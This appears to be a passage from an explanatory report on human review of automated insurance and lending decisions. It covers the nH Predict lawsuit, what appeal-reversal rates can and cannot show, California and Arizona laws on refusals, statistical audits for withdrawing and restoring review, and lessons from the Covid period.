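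The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction to refuse care that their policies covered. Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, says the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The most relevant evidence reported so far is a target in naviHealth's internal documents. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days or risk discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no freedom to depart from the prediction. If it applied to an average, they could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, the prediction could strongly influence the length of care even if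 a doctor signed every refusal. A court would still need to establish how the target worked and whether it changed decisions about these patients.

No court has found that nH Predict decided how long anyone's care should last. In February 2025 a judge let part of the lawsuit continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and the court refused in September. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* granted the plaintiffs' requests for further disclosure fully or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion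 to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing about a late defence to the plaintiffs' claim that they had overpaid for their insurance.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

According to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that more than 90% of claim refusals were reversed when patients appealed, as were more than 80% of refused prior authorisations. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only appealed refusals and does not come from a test of nH Predict's accuracy.

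With those figures, 200 of every 100,000 refusals would lead to an appeal and 180 would be reversed. Nobody would challenge the other 99,800, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

More generally, if a share *a* of refusals leads to an appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of refusals that were wrong lies between

*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

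This assumes that every appeal was decided correctly, which van Terheyden's first appeal suggests is too generous.

The 0.2% figure may not describe nH Predict. PBS reported the same rate in federal data on more than 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021. The plaintiffs could have taken their figure from similar data, though this is unconfirmed.

People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of people whose claims are denied. They may have stronger cases, a determined doctor or a relative with time to make phone calls, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among everyone else. But some of the sickest patients may have good cases and be too ill to appeal, so the reversal rate could also be lower than that error rate.

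Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then a senior member of Congress, made a similar leap in a letter to Cigna. ProPublica reported that she cited figures showing that about 80% of appealed prior authorisation refusals were overturned, and suggested that, if they were representative, PxDx was making patients pay for care that Cigna should have covered. Her concern was reasonable, but prior authorisation involves different treatments and a different process, so the figures couldn't show how often PxDx was wrong.

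### What current appeal rates show

Better figures now exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, covers every kind of treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, summarises the inspector general's figures. The 2025 figures come from a KFF analysis reported in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*.

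| Prior authorisation requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | Refusals known to have been reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 12% | Rare | 67% | Unknown |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes), 2025 | 14% | Rare | 47% | Unknown |
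| Marketplace plans (mostly bought by individuals), 2025 | 18% | Rare | 43% | Unknown |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The 2025 data come from a newer reporting system, so the apparent rise in Medicare Advantage refusals from 7.7% to 12% may partly reflect a change in what insurers count.

These figures do show that insurers themselves reversed at least one in six refusals of nursing facility care. Refusal rates for these admissions also ranged from 0.4% to 23% across 19 parent companies, and differences between their patients seem unlikely to explain all of that variation. An examiner could use the figures to decide which insurers to investigate first.

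But they can't show how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. For nursing facility admissions, the formula gives a range of 17.1% to 99.1%. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the evidence she had, because the patient's doctor may have sent a missing report with the appeal.

The figures also do not isolate the effect of software. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers overturned 97% of appealed refusals for requests that naviHealth processed, compared with about 95% overall. If the reversal rate measured accuracy, naviHealth would look only slightly worse than the industry as a whole. To find out whether nH Predict makes more mistakes than other methods, investigators would need to review a random sample of unchallenged refusals, as in the blind second review described in the previous section.

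### What California and Arizona require

California and Arizona now require a person to make or review certain refusals. California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025 and added rules on software to laws that already limited who could refuse treatment on medical grounds. Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has applied since the start of July 2026.

| | California's SB 1120 | Arizona's HB 2175 |
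|---|---|---|
| Who must decide? | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues | The insurer's medical director must review the refusal |
| Which decisions? | Refusing, delaying or modifying care, wholly or partly because of medical necessity | Refusing a provider's claim on the basis of medical necessity, or directly refusing a prior authorisation that involves it |
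| What must the person examine? | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and her individual circumstances | The law does not list any documents, but the director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Can software approve alone? | Probably | Yes, because the law restricts only refusals |

California also regulates the software itself. The tool must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable, and can't base its decision solely on group data. A prediction of 19 days based only on what similar patients needed would break this rule. The rules cover algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so calling a system "simple sorting technology" would not exempt it.

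There is some doubt about whether California law allows automatic approvals. The law bars software from refusing, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds, but this ban does not cover approvals. However, the law also allows only clinicians to determine medical necessity, and does not expressly limit that rule to refusals. The more sensible reading is that automatic approvals are still legal, because the older rules it refers to restrict only who may refuse or modify care.

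The version of Arizona's law that passed the state's House of Representatives would have banned using AI to refuse claims or prior authorisations on medical grounds, according to the Arizona Legislature. The final law is much less strict and does not mention AI. Software can still recommend a refusal, as long as the medical director does more than accept it. Leaving out AI also avoids arguments about which systems count as AI, but the director has less guidance than in California about what to read.

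Neither law protects everyone. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan. They also generally don't govern coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so they would not have helped Gene Lokken. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

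### Automatic approval, human refusal

The laws let software approve a request but require a person to be involved in refusing it. This protects patients from the mistakes that harm them most without slowing approvals. Unlike the general right to contest a decision, it also protects people who would never appeal.

The rule affects cheap and expensive care differently. If a review costs *c*, a claim is worth *v*, and reviewers would refuse a share *s* of the claims that the software flags, the insurer saves money by reviewing them only if

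*s* × *v* > *c*

If a review costs $200, reviewing flagged claims for van Terheyden's $350 test saves the insurer money only when doctors would refuse more than 57% of them. Otherwise it is cheaper to pay every claim, as Cigna did before PxDx. The average Medicare payment for a stay in a skilled nursing facility was $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF. For a claim of that size, a $200 review saves money if doctors would refuse just 1.3% of the flagged requests. The asymmetric rule can therefore protect patients with small claims by making refusals uneconomic. Patients who need expensive care will still get refusals and will depend on the quality of the review.

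Reviewing each refusal individually costs money. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 refusals would take 25,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working full time for two months. If the insurer pays the claims instead, some of the money goes on unnecessary tests, and premiums may rise. Muney told ProPublica that manual review adds administrative expense and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unnecessary care. Arizona's budget staff could not estimate the cost of HB 2175 in advance, according to the Arizona Legislature.

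The rule also does nothing about wrongful approvals. Most of these cost only money, but an unnecessary operation can injure the patient. An insurer could refer a few dangerous procedures to a doctor even when the software recommends approval. This would do little in the case of PxDx, which checks bills after patients have been treated.

Insurers can also weaken the protection while appearing to comply:

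- **Batch signing.** A medical director who opens 50 files and closes each after a second could claim to have reviewed them individually. She would probably be breaking Arizona's requirement of independent medical judgement, but someone would have to prove it.
- **Pressure to hurry.** Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said that the company tracked her speed and threatened to fire her for working too slowly, as reported by Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*. She was finding real mistakes. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn baby needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's is one person's account, but it suggests that giving a doctor one file at a time is not enough if her employer rewards speed.
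- **Relabelling.** One of the patients who sued Cigna got a refusal because a procedure code was "missing or invalid". An insurer could describe more refusals as coding problems to keep them outside laws about medical necessity.
- **Partial approval.** A patient asks for 30 days of nursing care and software approves 14. California's law covers this because it includes modifications. Arizona's two new sections don't mention partial approvals, so the answer may depend on how the state's other insurance laws define a refusal.

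Records make batch signing easier to detect. Arizona no longer requires a medical director to physically sign a refusal of prior authorisation, but insurers must keep internal records of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. An examiner could use these records to count each director's refusals per day. If one doctor was responsible for 3,000 in a day, the examiner could identify batch signing with little need to read the files. In less obvious cases, the examiner would also need to know when the doctor opened the patient's records and what the doctor found there.

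An insurer can prevent many of these refusals without hiring more doctors. When the codes don't match, the software could ask the treating doctor to correct the diagnosis or explain the test before anyone proposes a refusal. If the doctor had answered "bone pain, suspected deficiency", Cigna could have paid for van Terheyden's test straight away. A medical director would then see only the claims the treating doctor couldn't resolve, and would have the doctor's explanation to assess as well as the two codes.

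## Reducing or restoring human review over time

Health insurers in California and Arizona have to keep a clinician involved in refusals, however good their software becomes. Firms can decide whether to keep many other human reviews, and they should reconsider from time to time because their software, customers and reviewers all change.

Human review makes decisions worse when reviewers add more errors than they correct, even if keeping the review looks cautious. Suppose an insurer gets 4,000 requests a month for refunds of up to £50, and pays £4 for each software decision to be checked by a person. The software is wrong in 0.5% of cases. The reviewers correct 40% of its errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. Over a year of 48,000 requests, they correct 96 of the 240 errors and add about 478 new ones. The insurer has spent £192,000 and made about 382 more mistakes than the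 software would have made alone.

### Withdrawing review in stages

An insurer that suspects this could stop the reviews overnight, but it would then have no way of knowing whether it was right. A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Define the class of cases narrowly, such as refunds of up to £50 requested by the policyholder. Write down what counts as a serious error and what result would bring the reviewers back. The FSB's June draft also prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results.
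2. Run the software alongside people. Staff decide each request without seeing the software's answer, and only their decision takes effect. A third person settles the disagreements, along with a random sample of the agreements, because both sides can make the same mistake.
3. Remove review from a random 10% of requests. Compare their errors, complaints and costs with those of the other 90%.
4. If the results are good enough, extend this to half of the requests and then to all of them, except for a permanent random sample that a person still checks in full.
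5. Restore review if the result written down in step 1 occurs.

Step 3 can reveal problems that step 2 misses, because the software's decisions have no consequences while it runs in the background. Once refunds arrive in seconds, some customers may start asking for money they aren't owed. Staff may also have been doing useful work that nobody recorded, such as noticing that a customer who wanted £20 back had moved house and was no longer insured at the right address. The 10% has to be random, because if managers pick the easiest requests, the trial will succeed even if the software is poor.

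The law may limit how far the firm can reduce human review. A UK insurer that removes human review from a significant decision, for example, has to provide the four safeguards for automated decisions described earlier.

### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the insurer carefully checks 300 randomly chosen refunds that the software handled alone and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is

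(1 − *p*)^300

If an insurer checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, *n* cases without an error put the rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

A few errors raise the limit, but don't make the sample useless:

| Serious errors found in 300 cases | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
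|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The insurer must not keep drawing new samples until it gets a clean one. If the true rate is 1% and it draws ten samples of 300, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample. It must also allow for checkers' mistakes. If seeded cases suggest that checkers catch only 80% of serious errors, a clean sample indicates a rate below about 1.25%.

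The 1% limit also applies only to the class as a whole. If 15 of the 300 requests came from people managing an elderly relative's policy, finding no errors among those 15 is compatible with that group having an error rate of up to 18%.

For small refunds, a limit of 1% is probably enough, because it allows at most 480 mistakes a year. Even if each mistake cost somebody £50, the total would be £24,000, far less than the £192,000 the reviews cost. The insurer could also correct any mistake it learned about.

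Life cover is different because an insurer that refuses 40 people a month can't collect enough evidence to justify withdrawing the review. It makes 480 refusals a year, so an error rate of 1% would leave about five families a year wrongly without protection. To get the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 refusals without a serious error. That would take more than six years, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. It should therefore keep its underwriters and, if they turn out to add errors, improve how they review cases.

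### The permanent audit sample

After withdrawing human review, the insurer needs to know if the software gets worse. Suppose a person fully checks 100 randomly chosen refund decisions a month, without seeing what the software decided. The insurer will restore review if she finds three or more errors in a month.

| True error rate | Chance of restoring review in any one month |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% |
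| 2% | 32% |
| 4% | 77% |

If the software stays as good as it was, the insurer will have a false alarm about once every six years. A jump in the error rate to 4% would probably trigger the rule within a month or two, but a rise to 2% would take about three months on average to trigger it, and the software would make about 240 mistakes in that time. That's tolerable for small refunds. For decisions that affect customers more, the insurer could check 300 cases a month, or restore review after fewer errors and accept more false alarms.

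The sample has to include refunds the software paid as well as those it refused. The audit also has to be permanent, even though a manager may want to cut it after two years without an alarm. At £10 a check, it costs £1,000 a month, compared with £16,000 for reviewing everything. For loans, the audit can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the bank still needs some of the methods described earlier to estimate that.

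### When to bring people back

An audit sample is slow, so a firm also needs triggers that don't depend on finding errors. The thresholds below are examples:

| Trigger | Rule set in advance | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants change | The share of applicants unlike those in the training data doubles, or a new broker supplies 10% of applications | A person reviews the unfamiliar cases, or all of that broker's |
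| Errors or complaints rise | Three errors in the monthly sample, or twice the usual number of upheld complaints | Staff review the whole class until someone finds the cause |
| The model changes | Any new version, including one from a supplier | The new version runs alongside people before it decides alone |
| The product changes | Any new product, or new terms for an old one | Staff review every case, because the old results no longer apply |
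| A supplier fails | The service stops, or returns incomplete results | The firm pauses new cases or handles them by hand |

The firm should accept much weaker evidence for restoring human review than for withdrawing it. Restoring review by mistake wastes some staff time, but waiting for 95% confidence that the software has got worse could harm hundreds of customers.

The Jersey Financial Services Commission's guidance includes a scenario about drift, meaning a decline in a model's performance as conditions change. A firm's fraud model works well until fraudsters change their methods, and the firm doesn't notice the decline until after a significant fraud. The suggested controls include tracking false alarms and missed frauds, setting thresholds for escalation, and increasing human review when performance drops.

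Missed frauds are much harder to track than false alarms. Analysts who open only the payments the model flags will see every false alarm but none of the missed frauds, which the firm may learn about weeks later, when customers report them. Checking a random sample of unflagged payments would help, but fraud is so rare that the sample might contain none. The firm should also track how much fraud customers report and how long they take to report it.

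In another of the commission's scenarios, an outside AI service that helps a firm read new customers' documents stops working. The firm no longer sees warning signs but keeps accepting customers as normal. An unchecked file looks the same as a file with nothing wrong. The pipeline should therefore require a message confirming that the check took place, and stop if none arrives.

The commission suggests pausing, limiting or manually reviewing applications during such an outage. Staffing determines which of these is possible. If 200 customers apply each day and a manual check takes 20 minutes, the firm needs about 67 hours of work a day. Three trained people working seven hours each can do about 63 checks, so the other 137 would have to wait, and the firm should decide beforehand who goes first.

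The FSB's draft says a firm can increase human review or limit a system to lower-risk uses until concerns ease, and that such measures are often temporary while the firm deals with the underlying problem.

### When payments stopped and credit scores rose

Most of these triggers depend on a problem showing up in the firm's data. During the pandemic, the data made many borrowers look safer.

In 2020, governments and banks let borrowers postpone payments. The BIS's *Payment holidays in the age of Covid* (2020) pointed out that borrowers still had to repay the money later. But credit records often didn't show the missed payments. Fannie Mae (2020), which buys mortgages from US lenders, told the firms that collect mortgage payments to suspend credit reporting when a borrower's hardship was related to Covid.

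The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that credit scores rose by an average of 14 points among homeowners who took this relief and 7 points among those who didn't, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). Credit records showed the first group as still paying. About 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when the relief began, and most of them then appeared up to date.

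Postponed payments helped raise credit scores, but Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) argue in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that scores rose mainly because people were using less of their credit card limits, especially people with the lowest scores. Owing less on a card is a real improvement, but it may not last if it comes from government payments and closed restaurants.

Arrears on car loans and credit cards fell to near-record lows early in the pandemic, but by the third quarter of 2023 they were above their pre-pandemic levels (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024). *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (2023), an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found a high rate of card arrears among people whose scores had improved. It calls this "suggestive evidence" that they differed financially from people whose scores had improved in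 earlier years. The same score may therefore have meant a higher risk in 2021 than in 2019.

A bank watching only its own results could have missed this. Scores were rising, few borrowers were defaulting, and a model doesn't flag an applicant as unfamiliar for having a better score. The warning was in the new rules on what lenders reported, not in the data. Firms should therefore add to the list of triggers any change in how others record the data a model uses.

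Around 35% of banks surveyed in August 2020 said the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021). The survey covered only 26 banks, but they held about 88% of UK bank assets. It didn't measure how much worse the models had become.

### What lenders did instead

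Banks relied more on human judgement during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, reported in its *Newsletter on Covid-19 related credit risk issues* (2022) that the number of days a borrower was late had become an ineffective warning sign. Banks overrode their models more often and gave more weight to qualitative assessments. Some also used manual workarounds to track borrowers with postponed payments. The committee thought these adjustments were generally appropriate but that banks could control them better.

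US mortgage lenders also had to change what their underwriters checked. In March 2020, Fannie Mae announced temporary policies on confirming a borrower's employment and judging whether their income would continue. It revised its letter to lenders setting out these policies, *Impact of COVID-19 on Originations* (2020), eleven times by 10 December. In one revision, Fannie Mae added requirements for self-employed borrowers and told lenders not to count payments missed during Covid relief as past arrears under one of its rules, according to WBK's *Fannie Mae Lender Letter Adds Borrower Eligibility and Self-Employment Income Requirements*.

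Tax returns had settled the electrician's case in normal times, but in May 2020 they would have been little help in judging whether someone like him had any work. An underwriter could learn more from the previous month's bank statements and a list of his current jobs, but she couldn't find out how long the restrictions would last. Fannie Mae's *Selling Loans in Forbearance Due to COVID-19* (2020) notes that even as lenders added checks on income, more borrowers were getting payment relief after taking out a loan but before the lender sold it to Fannie Mae.

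Referring every application to a person would therefore have been a poor response by itself. The bank also had to deal with doubts about the whole economy, for instance by lending less to certain industries. The Basel Committee reports that most banks adjusted their lending standards, which became noticeably stricter for sectors such as tourism, energy and the arts.

Banks then had to decide what to do with the data from this period. Some left it out when building new models, while others kept it and adjusted the results by judgement. Leaving it out avoids training a model to predict that people repay when the economy collapses, but the model then has no basis for predicting repayment in the next emergency in which governments support borrowers.

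### How valuers declared uncertainty and lifted it

On 17 March 2020, RICS, the professional body for surveyors, recommended that property valuers warn clients with a standard "material uncertainty" clause, according to RPC's *Certainly Uncertain*. In the wording quoted by AREF (2020), a property funds association, valuers said they faced unprecedented circumstances and could give less weight to earlier market evidence, so clients should treat the valuation with more caution than usual.

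A valuer normally inspects a building and compares it with others that sold recently. RICS warned that inspections might be difficult and recent sales harder to find. It stressed that the clause did not mean valuers were unable to value a property. A credit model could have given the electrician the same 6% in April 2020 as in February, with no indication to the underwriter that the figure had become less reliable.

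The valuers could also follow published criteria for removing the warning. In May 2020, RICS (2020) told them to consider particular kinds of property instead of waiting for a single date when everything returned to normal. Among other things, they could consider whether enough sales had taken place since the restrictions began, whether buyers could borrow, and whether inspections were possible again. A building leased to the government for at least another 20 years might need the warning less than a hotel.

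By 9 September, RICS was recommending that valuers remove the material uncertainty warning for all UK property except some assets valued on their trading potential, mostly in leisure and hospitality. Investment Week's *RICS rules out material uncertainty across UK property sector despite lockdown* reports that RICS kept that advice during a later lockdown. A member of the forum that advised RICS explained that there was now an observable market. The lockdown itself did not justify the warning if valuers had enough evidence.

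A bank that restores human review for self-employed applicants in a crisis should write down what would end it, such as three months of bank statements that again predict who pays on time. It could then end review for electricians before hotel owners. Without such criteria, an emergency review may continue for years because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

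A firm can restore review only if it still has people who know how to do it. The Chinese lender described earlier needed loan officers again two years after automating, and those with no experience of a borrower's industry did worse.

Evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

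The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. Its doctors were still examining patients regularly, so it is better evidence about the effects of relying on AI than about the effects of seeing few cases. AI doesn't always weaken skills, and the study of medical novices described earlier found that it could help them learn. There seems to be little direct evidence about underwriters or claims handlers.

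The audit sample gives staff only a little practice. If ten handlers share 100 refund checks a month, each gets ten, and with an error rate of 0.5% a handler would see a mistake about once every 20 months. The insurer should add old files with known errors, including difficult ones, to the checks. Twice a year it could also switch off the software for a morning and have staff handle the requests themselves. This would show whether they can still do the work and how many requests they could handle during a real outage.

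Some managers may prefer to keep the full review so that staff stay in practice, but it would give handlers little practice at finding the software's errors. Only about 240 of the 48,000 requests a year would contain one, so handlers would mostly be confirming correct decisions.
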